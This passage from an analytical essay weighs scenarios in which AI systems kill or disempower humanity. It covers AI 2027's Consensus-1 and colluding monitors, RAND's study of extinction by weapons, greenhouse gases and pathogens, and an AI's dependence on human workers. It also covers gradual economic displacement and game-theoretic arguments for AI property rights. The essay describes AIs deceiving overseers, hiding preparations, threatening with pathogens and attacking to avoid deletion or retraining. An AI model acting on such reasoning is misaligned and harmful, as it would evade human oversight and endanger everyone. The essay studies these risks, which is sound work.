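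Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival. Under Greenblatt's definition, the victims still count as dead unless they would have accepted this on reflection. The AI later fills offices with engineered, human-like creatures that excitedly approve of everything it does and are to humans what corgis are to wolves.

By 2030, though, the AI's advantage is no longer narrow. People in the story know that the machines could overpower them easily, and Consensus-1 kills them because they are in the way of its factories. *AI 2027* gives Agent-4 almost no concern for what people want, and compares this to how little most people care about the preferences of insects. Consensus-1 uses a pathogen, but its motive is the kind of industrial expansion that a far stronger AI would carry out, and a slight concern for people might have prevented the killing. *AI 2027* is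 therefore better evidence about when an AI would choose to strike than about how a desperate one would behave. Its dates matter less than the order of events. The forecast for superintelligence later moved to 2034, with no date given for extinction, as the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the attack is too easy. He calls biological doom "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes, because it gives only one side the benefits of superhuman AI. He wants people to have their own AI systems that run locally and are explicitly loyal to them. Kokotajlo answered in the online discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that in the scenario's race ending, humanity never works out how to make AI loyal. The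 scenario supports his answer, since the systems assigned to monitor Agent-5 are either obsolete or colluding with it.

But this reply does not cover an AI with a narrow lead. People may then still have slightly weaker systems that they can trust, and those systems could help them detect an outbreak or protect themselves from it. Better defences would reduce what the AI could gain by attacking, perhaps enough to make an attack pointless. Buterin's objection is therefore strongest when an AI's lead is narrow, which is also when the AI would have most reason to kill.

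### What RAND concluded about killing everyone

Three RAND researchers, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, were initially sceptical that AI could cause human extinction. In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer, the scientist, explains that they asked whether an AI could succeed in killing people, not whether it would want to, and counted only human extinction as success.

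Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched them all, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. Fires in the most fuel-rich places on Earth would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the land that people could farm.

The climate findings were less reassuring, because industry can make greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide, some of which persist for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic that people produce each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Faster warming from carbon dioxide alone would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles if they had to. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could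 wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's report as calling such a release "a true extinction threat" that might falsify the researchers' starting hypothesis. The researchers were unsure what an AI would contribute to it. An AI would also have to hide production on this scale from international monitors, so this seems a poor plan for an AI that people could still shut down.

RAND found the pandemic case hardest to settle. Vermeer gives the example of a pathogen that kills 99.99% of people. Out of eight billion, it would leave

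8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

people alive, and he thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that an attacker could probably achieve nearly 100% lethality among the people it reached. But communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find some other way to kill them. The report reached no verdict on whether this made extinction likely, saying only that its authors could not rule it out.

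In each scenario, RAND thought that an AI would need four things to finish the task:

- It would need the objective of causing human extinction.
- It would need control of the physical systems involved, such as laboratories, factories or weapons.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping, and hide its actions for long enough.
- It would have to keep operating after the people who maintained it were dead.

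Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of these four were missing, but he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

An AI could meet the first requirement without hating people or valuing their deaths for their own sake, since it could adopt extinction as a step towards something else, as Consensus-1 does. An AI that only wants to win has a strong motive to kill many people if its advantage is narrow, but it doesn't need to kill everyone. Once the survivors are too few or too disorganised to resist, more killing adds almost nothing to its chance of success, so it has a much weaker motive to kill the last million.

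Existential Risk Observatory criticises RAND for limiting its analysis to three methods, when an AI much smarter than the researchers might find others. A reader of its essay replied that the obvious first step would be to name one. Failing to think of another method doesn't prove that none exists, but the possibility that one exists isn't evidence of how likely it is to work. The Observatory's criticism applies better to a superintelligence than to an AI only slightly ahead of its opponents.

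AI developers regularly test whether their models could help people make biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, novices with language models were not significantly more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what novices could do with the best models of late 2026. Neither result shows whether an AI could carry out an attack on its own, or keep running afterwards.

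### Reaching the last survivors

Some participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, doubted that AI would cause extinction because they thought killing nearly everyone would be too hard. The tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. An attacker would have to kill about 99.99994% of eight billion people to reach that threshold. Vermeer's hypothetical pathogen would leave about 800,000 people alive, 160 times the threshold.

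The usual reply is that an AI could hunt down the survivors. *AI 2027* describes drones doing this, but only in half a sentence. People have recovered from plagues partly because nothing was hunting the survivors, so a general argument from human resilience seems weak against an opponent that can search every island and valley for years.

But hunting people requires working machines. Drones need power, spare parts and somewhere to land, and the AI directing them needs data centres. If the first attack kills the people who run all of this, the AI may be unable to hunt the survivors. The Sociable quotes RAND's conclusion that, once enough people had died, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down." Hunting down survivors is therefore a convincing plan for Consensus-1, which has its own robot economy, but a poor one for an AI that depends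 on human technicians.

An AI might also leave the survivors alone for a while. Scattered communities without electricity would not threaten it, and searching for them would use machines it needed for repairs. RAND warned that a collapsed society would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so a small population might die out without further attack. If the AI did rebuild, its industry could eventually make their land uninhabitable. A slight concern for people would then matter again, because the AI would no longer need to kill them to win.

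### An AI that still needs people

The forecasting and research group AI Impacts has made the most direct case against an early strike. It was responding to Yudkowsky's claim that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts argues that if that happened today, the AI would be doomed as well.

Data centres run on electricity from a grid that people operate, and other people make its replacement parts. The specialised chips that run AI last roughly five to seven years, and making new ones depends on one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Only a few companies, spread across several countries, can carry out each step. Much of what their engineers know is not written down, because they learned it on the job from other engineers. Rival organisations have struggled to copy it despite strong incentives.

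A very capable AI might work all of this out for itself. AI Impacts accepts this but thinks the AI would have to practise before it could be confident. Robots with hands as good as a person's would help, but most people have such hands and still could not repair a turbine or run a chip factory. An AI that killed everyone before testing its skills would be risking its entire future. If it did test them, people would have a good chance of noticing, because it is much easier to see that an AI is making its own chips than to tell whether it is lying about its goals.

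The AI could instead persuade or force the necessary workers to help until it no longer needed them. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the workers live all over the world. AI Impacts also considers an AI that doesn't mind destroying itself. Such an AI probably lacks the long-term goals that would make taking power attractive, but the possibility deserves some attention because humans sometimes commit murder-suicide.

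One reader complained that the essay never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side. An AI that wanted to survive would look for partial solutions. It might stockpile chips, shut down most of its copies to save power, or secure a few sites with their own electricity supply. If the power stayed on, chips that last for years would give it time to learn how to make more. The reader agreed that the AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

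That question is partly about robots. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo describes superintelligences in a data centre controlling today's best robots as they weld, screw and build. Before that, he says, unskilled workers could follow an AI's instructions on their phones. He thinks countries and companies would be under enormous pressure to build an economy that works this way, because the first to do so would gain unheard-of economic and military advantages.

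*AI 2027* follows this plan closely. High salaries draw displaced workers into the special economic zones, where Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. If output then doubled once a year, the total built by the strike in mid-2030 would be

12 million × (2^1.5 − 1) / ln 2 ≈ 32 million.

The paper forecasts faster growth than this, at least while the zones can trade with the rest of the economy. It is hard to say whether tens of millions of robots could maintain every power plant, mine and chip factory that the AI needed, but an AI with that workforce would be in a very different position from one that depended on the ordinary grid.

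The scenario also exposes a weakness in the argument from dependence. AI Impacts expects that people would notice an AI learning to supply itself, and that asking an AI to prove it could do so would be obviously dangerous. In *AI 2027*, both governments ask for almost exactly this because each fears the other's weapons, and investors put in trillions of dollars. Everyone can see what the factories are, but most people regard them as economic growth. If automation happens this way, the AI would hardly need to hide its preparations.

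Even complete dependence on human labour would not protect everyone. The AI would need engineers, miners, farmers and many others, but perhaps not all eight billion people. Killing everybody before replacing them would be foolish, but the AI might not lose by killing a large minority, especially if it could keep its essential workers safe. It might also misjudge what it needs. An AI that wrongly believed it could run the grid without people might kill a great many of them before its mistake destroyed it.

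### Failed attempts, threats and human allies

Greenblatt thinks a failed takeover attempt could also cause mass death. An AI might release a pathogen, kill hundreds of millions of people, and still fail to take over. He thinks this becomes much more likely if many AI systems have escaped human control, because with more of them, there is a greater chance that at least one would gain from a pandemic. Measures that could not prevent a takeover in the long run might still save many lives by stopping some of the earlier attempts.

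If an AI kills people in a failed takeover attempt and humans remain in control, an estimate of expected deaths given a takeover does not include those victims, because no takeover has occurred. It would include them if another AI took over ten years later. The estimate may therefore understate how many people AI systems would kill while competing with humans for power.

Greenblatt's own guess for deaths from the takeover itself assumes that industrial expansion does not cause extinction. On that assumption, he expects about 25% of people to die on average, with a 5% chance that everyone does. If *x* is the average share of people who die when some survive, then

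0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × *x* = 0.25,

which gives *x* ≈ 0.21. Only a fifth of the expected deaths come from extinction. The rest come from takeovers that leave survivors, and the average hides a wide range. Greenblatt thinks the takeover could kill most people or almost no one. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so the figures are better read as a summary of his views than as measurements.

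History offers some support for the low end of that range. Existential Risk Observatory points out that conquerors seldom take control by killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. That figure leaves out the soldiers and civilians who died in the four days of fighting before the bombing, and the Dutch also knew that an army was already inside their country. Even so, the example supports the general point that an attacker that shows it can destroy cities may not have to destroy many.

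A pathogen could also serve as a threat. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview, the researcher Carl Shulman says an AI might threaten mutual destruction with biological weapons while offering cooperating countries technology and other advantages. The takeover might kill almost nobody if governments gave in, or billions if they thought the AI was bluffing. The threat would be less believable if the AI depended on people, since carrying it out could destroy the AI too. But nuclear deterrence has worked for decades, even though carrying out those threats would be close to suicidal.

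Offering rewards, unlike making threats, gives the AI people who want it to succeed. These allies could own property, guard buildings, repair machines and argue its case in public. Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could hire people with stolen money, and the workers might never learn who employed them. An AI that relied on such help would have good reason not to start a pandemic, because it would kill allies as well as enemies. This is the best prospect for people facing an AI with a narrow advantage, because their survival would be useful to the AI even if it didn't care about them.

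But every factory the allies helped to build would bring the AI closer to managing without them. Once it could, their survival would depend on whether it kept its promises to them.

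## Gradual displacement in which people lose the means to live

An AI that still depends on human workers has a reason to keep them alive, at least until machines can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments similarly serve people largely because they need people's labour, taxes and consent, and that AI could remove this need even if no AI system plots against people and nobody attacks them. In the future they describe, people lose their jobs first, then their influence, and in the worst case their ability to buy food.

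### Why economies and states serve people

In a modern economy, people are both the workers and the customers. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and that labour's share has stayed around 60% for over a century. Someone in a rich city can reliably buy coffee because the buyer earns a living, and because farmers, shippers and baristas earn theirs by supplying it, whether or not they care about the buyer. If AI did all this work, the money would no longer go to workers, and people would have much less say over what the economy produced.

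Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines could not do. AI might take over that new work too. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into adopting AI, since it can work around the clock and a firm can copy it as often as its computers allow. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Young people would also have less reason to spend years training for a profession that AI was about to take over, leaving employers with fewer skilled people to hire.

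People might get little warning from their wages. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains how wages could fall below what a person needs to live on. If AI systems multiply faster than factories and infrastructure, a huge number of capable workers will compete for a limited stock of physical capital, so one more worker will add very little. An employer would then pay a person no more than an AI would cost for the same work, even if that was less than the price of food.

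Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that this dependence led states to provide schools and extend political rights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) observes that a country's influence used to depend on its wealth and population, whereas AI can turn capital into labour. Even a dictator needs police officers to follow his orders, and they may refuse to shoot at their neighbours. Automated police and soldiers would remove that check, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began.

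Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood to show how taxes on labour would lose their importance. The most that a government can raise from them, as a share of GDP, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε is an elasticity that governs how much labour income there is to tax. With ε at 0.5, to pick a round number, the maximum is about 46% of GDP when capital takes 40% of income, and about 5% when capital takes 95%. In the second case, the government would live mainly off AI companies and would lose little revenue if its citizens were too poor or ill to work.

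Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is better evidence for a loss of influence than for starvation. Citizens of Kuwait and Qatar, which get most of their public revenue from oil and gas, have little power to remove their rulers but receive generous subsidies and public jobs. However, an oil state's rulers, soldiers and officials are human, and many have relatives among the population. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that could run without people in those roles.

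Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that killed off its followers would soon run out of people to spread it, which roughly limited how harmful a successful ideology could be. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of the world's culture, they could keep such an ideology going without human followers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which disputes much of the paper, accepts this point but adds that people have strong instincts against dying and would still choose what to read and watch.

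### From relative to absolute disempowerment

Under relative disempowerment, people might become ten times richer while the economy grew a thousandfold, leaving them very comfortable on a hundredth of their former share. They might live on investments or government payments, and the usual economic statistics would look excellent. This loss of control would not kill anyone, but Kulveit and colleagues think the prosperity could hide how much control people had lost.

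Gradual displacement becomes dangerous when AI-run firms start to outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Farmland can serve as a rough example. A hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes a year, worth perhaps $800. A hectare of solar farm might produce 100 kilowatts on average, or 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which would sell for about $26,000 at three cents each. Most of that money now pays for the panels and their installation, which is one reason farmers can still afford land. If robots made and installed panels for almost nothing, and data centres kept buying the power, a landowner could earn far more from electricity than from wheat. Wheat would have to become many times more expensive for the land to remain a wheat field.

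Firms might also stop making things for people. A fertiliser plant or a refrigerated warehouse needs a certain volume of trade to be worth running, and if human customers accounted for a tiny share of all spending, the owner might earn more by converting the site for AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that goods requiring a lot of physical resources would become expensive first, and that some necessities might eventually cost more than people could pay. Entertainment could stay abundant even if people could not afford food, because the thinking needed to produce it would be cheap.

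A government could prevent this by distributing money or reserving land for farming. In the most extreme case, though, Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state that pursues its own survival and regards people as an inconvenience or a threat. It would not need their taxes or fear a revolt, and its laws might be too complicated for anyone to challenge without help from AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar route, in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. It concludes that this risk would largely have to be managed after the AI was in use, by controlling how it spreads through society and making sure people's needs are met.

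### An illustration of how people run out of money

Kulveit and colleagues do not forecast prices, so the growth rates here are invented. Suppose that people start with ten times the income they need for food, shelter and other necessities. If the price of necessities rises by a fraction *p* each year and income by a fraction *g*, people can no longer afford them after

*T* = ln 10 / ln((1 + *p*) / (1 + *g*)) years.

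With necessities rising by 20% a year, the result depends heavily on income:

| Yearly growth in income | Years until people cannot afford necessities |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 13 |
| 15% | about 54 |
| 20% | never |

In the second case, income grows about 1,900-fold over the 54 years. If the prices of other goods stayed the same, people could buy 1,900 times as many of them and still be unable to afford food. Average income would therefore be a poor guide to whether people were safe, and a government that wanted to protect them would have to track the price of necessities.

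A high starting income helps less than one might expect. If incomes stay flat, someone who starts with a hundred times the income they need lasts about 25 years, only twice as long as someone who starts with ten times. Someone who starts with twice what they need lasts less than four years. Many of the world's poorest people would therefore be in danger long before an average worker in a rich country, and their deaths could serve as a warning to everyone else if people with power noticed.

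The table also shows that people would survive if their income kept up with the price of necessities, even if it grew more slowly than the whole economy.

### The Production Web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a more physical version of this future in 2021. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells a story that begins with software that advises managers. The software soon does most of the managing itself, and companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, trade increasingly with one another. Their robots can build almost anything, and within a few years the network, which Critch calls the production web, needs nothing from outside. Most of its human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

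At first people benefit, because the companies sell them plenty of cheap goods. This also makes it hard to prove in court that the companies have harmed anyone. Then the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with long-term human survival, their facilities are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs, so the companies no longer have to please anybody. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines do not, until the last people die.

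Critch tells the story three times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep up by automating and governments demand better reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. By then, shutting the companies down would mean a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. All the versions end in extinction, because competition to produce more leads to the same outcome no matter who takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one person wanders off or another takes the lead. Making a single company's AI safe might change little if a competitor took over its business.

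Oxygen is the least at risk of the three resources he names. Burning fuel uses up roughly 40 billion tonnes of it a year, and the atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes, so removing half would take some 15,000 years at today's rate. Farmland and fresh water could run short much sooner, and the climate could also become intolerable much sooner. If energy use on Earth grew by 25% a year, waste heat would equal the sunlight the planet absorbs after about 39 years, but it would warm the planet by only a little more than one degree in the first 22. A gradual takeover could therefore leave Earth as uninhabitable as a sudden one could, after two decades in which people could easily have dismissed the danger.

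The story explains less well why the companies would keep producing while their shareholders were dying. An AI chief executive loyal to the shareholders would presumably warn them and use some of the company's wealth to grow food. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque sets of parameters, which training had shaped to produce good business results in the early days. His story therefore seems to need AI systems that are at least somewhat misaligned. Competition could explain why people would put such systems in charge, since a board that stopped to check every decision would lose to one that didn't. It is less clear that competition would prevent every company from setting aside enough for people to live on.

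In a 2024 forecast that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch expects that if humanity gradually cedes control in a way that leads to extinction, this will most likely happen in the 2030s, with the last survivors dying in the 2040s.

### Dying out through low birth rates

People could also disappear without anyone starving, if they had too few children. Kulveit and colleagues discuss AI romantic partners and very engaging virtual worlds, and it is easy to imagine that these would lower birth rates, but they make no forecast about births. Simple arithmetic shows how slow this route would be. Suppose that each generation is half the size of the last, which corresponds to about one child per woman. Eight billion people would become one million after

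log₂(8,000,000,000 / 1,000,000) = log₂(8,000) ≈ 13 generations,

or about 390 years if a generation lasts 30 years.

Nearly eight million people would still be alive after 300 years, the limit in Greenblatt's definition of extinction. For low birth rates alone to cause extinction within that time, each generation would have to be only about a tenth as large as the last, which means roughly one child for every five women worldwide.

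A decline like that would be unlikely to continue by accident. Some families and communities have more children than others, and if their descendants did the same, they would make up a growing share of the population until it stopped shrinking. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct, and that anyone who predicts its extinction has to state their assumptions about biology and technology. For instance, fertility treatment or artificial wombs might reverse the decline if people could still get them.

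Disempowerment would make the decline in birth rates harder to reverse. People who could barely feed themselves might not be able to afford children, and AI systems that controlled housing and medicine could keep birth rates low everywhere without killing anyone. The people alive at the time of the takeover could still live out their lives, so low birth rates threaten humanity's distant future much more than they threaten anyone alive today.

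### Would a rich economy let people starve?

Writers disagree about how likely disempowered people are to die. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans are unlikely to survive disempowerment for long. Kulveit and colleagues say only that it could plausibly lead to extinction or something similar, because human flourishing takes substantial resources. But survival takes far fewer resources than flourishing, so people could have too little to flourish and still have enough to survive.

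Suppose that keeping someone alive costs $1,000 a year at today's prices. For eight billion people, that comes to $8 trillion, or 8% of a $100 trillion world economy. Let the price of necessities rise by 20% a year, as in the illustration, while the economy grows by 25%, a rate that *The AI Risk Spectrum* considers possible. After 13 years, when people on flat incomes can no longer afford to eat, it would take

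8% × (1.20 / 1.25)¹³ ≈ 4.7%

of world output to keep everyone alive. After 54 years, it would take less than 1%. People would be starving in an economy that could easily feed them. Saving them would become harder over time only if necessities rose in price faster than the economy grew, perhaps because industry was ruining the land and climate.

Governments already know how to redistribute money on this scale. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the worry that AI-run corporations would hasten gradual disempowerment. It argues that governments could tax those corporations' assets and redistribute the money, especially to people who had lost their jobs, and that people would still be able to vote and regulate AI. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models (for example, ten cents on each dollar of usage). They would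 tax AI where people use it, so that countries without their own AI companies also received revenue.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the token tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. They propose it for an economy in which people earn much less from work but are still the main consumers. They leave aside a later stage, in which AI systems both produce and consume most of what the economy makes. People would be most likely to starve in that later stage, so the tax would protect them only if it led to a lasting arrangement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone a sum of money from AI taxes, which they would be legally required to invest, spending only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new state decision each year, for as long as the law protected what they owned.

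It also argues that people would have time to act. If everyone stood to lose everything, everyone, including presidents and the heads of AI companies, would have an enormous incentive to prevent it. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and reliable AI advisers could warn them and help them reach an agreement. At worst, leaders might wait in a bunker or as uploaded minds while their AI systems competed, then take back control. Its guess is that a future in which AI does what its developers want and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

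The essay then tries to make the strongest case for the opposing view. In its scenario, some twenty companies in several rival blocs sell AI that flatters its users and plays down distant risks. More people come to believe that AI ought to inherit the world, partly because this justifies what they are already doing. Those who object lose ground because they use less AI and start fewer companies. The essay concludes that this is more persuasive than expected as an account of how people might lose control, but much less persuasive as an account of how everyone might die. It would probably take decades of cultural change for people to accept their own deaths. Culture might change more slowly if medicine greatly extended lives, since older generations would still be around.

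Kulveit and colleagues reply that remedies that look adequate individually may fail together. If the state supports people who have no work, it gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. If it protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains more control over what they believe. Giving voters more power over the state helps only while AI is not shaping their opinions. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up essay by one of them, compares experts' reasoning to a shell game, because each expert assumes that some institution outside their own field will keep people in power, when all the institutions are coming to rely on people less.

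This is a good objection to trusting any single safeguard, but it doesn't show that all of them would fail. In the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit argued that taxing AI would make people depend more on the state. The essay's author asked why, since wages and property already depend on it completely. One answer is that a state that fails its people today soon runs short of revenue and soldiers, while an automated state might not.

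Kulveit also doubts that leaders would stay in charge. He expects government AI to serve the institution rather than its nominal head. He compares this to Britain, which still collects taxes in the King's name although the King has almost no say in how the government spends them. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, his co-author David Duvenaud similarly asks how kings who once owned everything became figureheads. A commenter on the essay objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI both resisted their parliaments and were executed, and later British kings gave up their remaining power to keep their castles. This history is fairly encouraging for human survival because the kings who gave way lived in comfort, although people still had a use for them.

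A more basic criticism, made by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback that makes disempowerment worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, fight over AI and change course, perhaps well before the technology arrives. The expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause upheaval, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

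Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect competitors to displace those who hold back. Jedlička's criticism is strongest for the early stages, when strikes and elections could still stop a government or a company. It is weaker once machines do the work and guard the buildings. People could also die in a violent early struggle, even if it prevented the takeover. A slow takeover therefore gives people an advantage only if they act while others still need their cooperation.

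A company that fed people at its own expense might lose to a competitor that did not, so the money for food would have to come from a tax on all companies. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries have the same problem, because those that limit AI to protect their citizens could become weaker than those that don't.

But a country can grow its own food without being a leading power. For everyone to die of poverty, every government would have to stop supporting its people, and every community that could farm would have to lose its land. A few countries that kept feeding their citizens could prevent extinction even if billions died elsewhere. They would still need stronger powers to leave them alone, and they could not keep the planet habitable by themselves.

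## Gradual displacement in which human property rights survive

People who can no longer earn a living might still live on what they own, as pensioners and rich heirs already do. All of humanity could live this way only if the AI systems in power left human savings, land and shares alone, even though nobody could force them to. In *The case for AI property rights*, a blog post last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would do this out of self-interest if people let them own property too. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells AI developers simulated environments for training their models.

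### Why AIs might leave human property alone

Assadi uses the example of Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win if it came to a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because everyone else would wonder who was next and stop working and investing. An AI that had earned wages, bought shares and signed contracts would have the same reason to worry if other AIs seized everything people owned.

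In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP interview with host Daniel Filan, Assadi explained which AIs would be most afraid if AIs robbed people. Suppose weak, medium and strong AIs all do useful work and people do none. If the AIs rob people for being useless, the weak AIs can see that newer models will soon make them useless too. Nobody could rob the strong AIs, but they hire and trade with weaker ones, which might go on strike or demand higher pay.

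Simple arithmetic shows when a seizure would pay. Let people own a share *h* of all wealth, and suppose that taking it would frighten the remaining owners enough to shrink the whole economy by a share *L*. The AIs together own 1 − *h* before the seizure and 1 − *L* after it, so they gain only if

*L* < *h*.

If people own half of everything, robbing them would leave the robbers worse off only if it destroyed more than half of the economy's value. If they own 1%, a loss of slightly more than 1% is enough. On this reasoning, people would be safer as minor owners than as major ones, and they would be in most danger early on, when they still owned most of the world but had stopped contributing to it. The argument depends on the loss a robbery would cause, *L*, which could be large or almost zero depending on whether AIs saw the robbery of humans as a threat to themselves.

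The economist Robin Hanson made a similar case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to offer and doesn't need to share the locals' values, so long as the locals respect other people's property. Hanson thought humanity could have a long and comfortable retirement if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to people. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, has described a peaceful takeover in which AIs lawfully gain most of the world's wealth and power. In his scenario, people live off their investments and hold a small share of a much richer world.

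### How trade could prevent a war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider an earlier stage, when AIs are roughly as capable as people and either side might defeat the other. The law now treats an AI as its developer's property, so a company can delete or retrain any system whose goals differ from its own. An AI that wants to keep its goals has reason to resist, and people have reason to strike before it does. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, give each outcome an illustrative value:

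| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs hold back** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment would make no difference, because it already expects people to delete it.

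A law against deleting AIs might not help much either. Salib and Goldstein suppose that it would raise an obedient AI's payoff from nothing to 1,500 and leave people with 3,500. The AI would then rather obey than fight for 1,000, and people would rather put it to work than leave it alone for 3,000. But this balance is easily upset. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. The AI might also expect people to repeal the law once it became inconvenient.

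Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs sign contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. No court could enforce a promise not to wipe out the other side, because the winner would have no court left to answer to. In their model, each trade brings each side a gain of only 3. But an attack ends the game, while trade can go on, and after 1,667 trades each side has made

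1,667 × 3 = 5,001,

which is more than it could have gained by attacking.

This calculation assumes that the AI values future gains as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just require more trades, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If an AI values each trade at a fraction *δ* of the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3 / (1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *δ* is above 0.9994. An AI that discounted by more than 0.06% per trade would do better to attack, however long trade lasted, unless the gains from each trade were larger or grew over time.

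War also remains possible after AIs gain these rights. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since 1,000 is better than nothing. Let *V* be the total value of peaceful trade to each side and *p* the chance that the other side will keep the peace. Trading is the better choice when

*pV* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

If *V* is 6,000, each side must be more than 50% sure that the other will keep the peace, but about 17% is enough if *V* is 10,000. Contract rights would therefore make peace possible between parties that trust each other only a little, and the more they gained from trade, the less trust they would need.

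But Salib and Goldstein admit that their proposal would stop protecting people if human labour lost its value, because AIs would eventually have bought all the land and materials they wanted, and people would have nothing left to sell them. People might still find work if AIs were short of computer chips, because an AI could save its chips for more valuable tasks by paying people to maintain its servers. If AIs were short of energy, however, human workers would use up energy that the AIs wanted. Salib and Goldstein expect that AIs would then have a strong incentive to take over the power supply and let people starve.

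### What Assadi changes

Assadi thinks people could survive even if AIs never wanted to hire them again. His argument depends on what AIs would lose by frightening one another, so it applies to the later stage that Salib and Goldstein's argument does not cover. But it requires many AIs with separate property. Salib and Goldstein model all AIs as one player, which they think may be realistic for the first human-level system because its copies could share the same goals. If they are right, the protection Assadi describes would be missing at first and appear only if AIs later became rivals.

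Assadi also argues that paying AIs would encourage companies to align them. A company that could not take its AI's earnings would recover its training costs only if the AI wanted to repay them. Filan objected that a company able to build an AI that wanted to do this could presumably make it safe in other ways too, so people would not need property law to protect them. Assadi replied that AIs' values may drift over the generations, so that people who at first rely on alignment end up relying on property rights. If alignment proved hard from the beginning, companies would have little reason to build AIs that kept all their wages, and his proposal would work like a pause in AI development.

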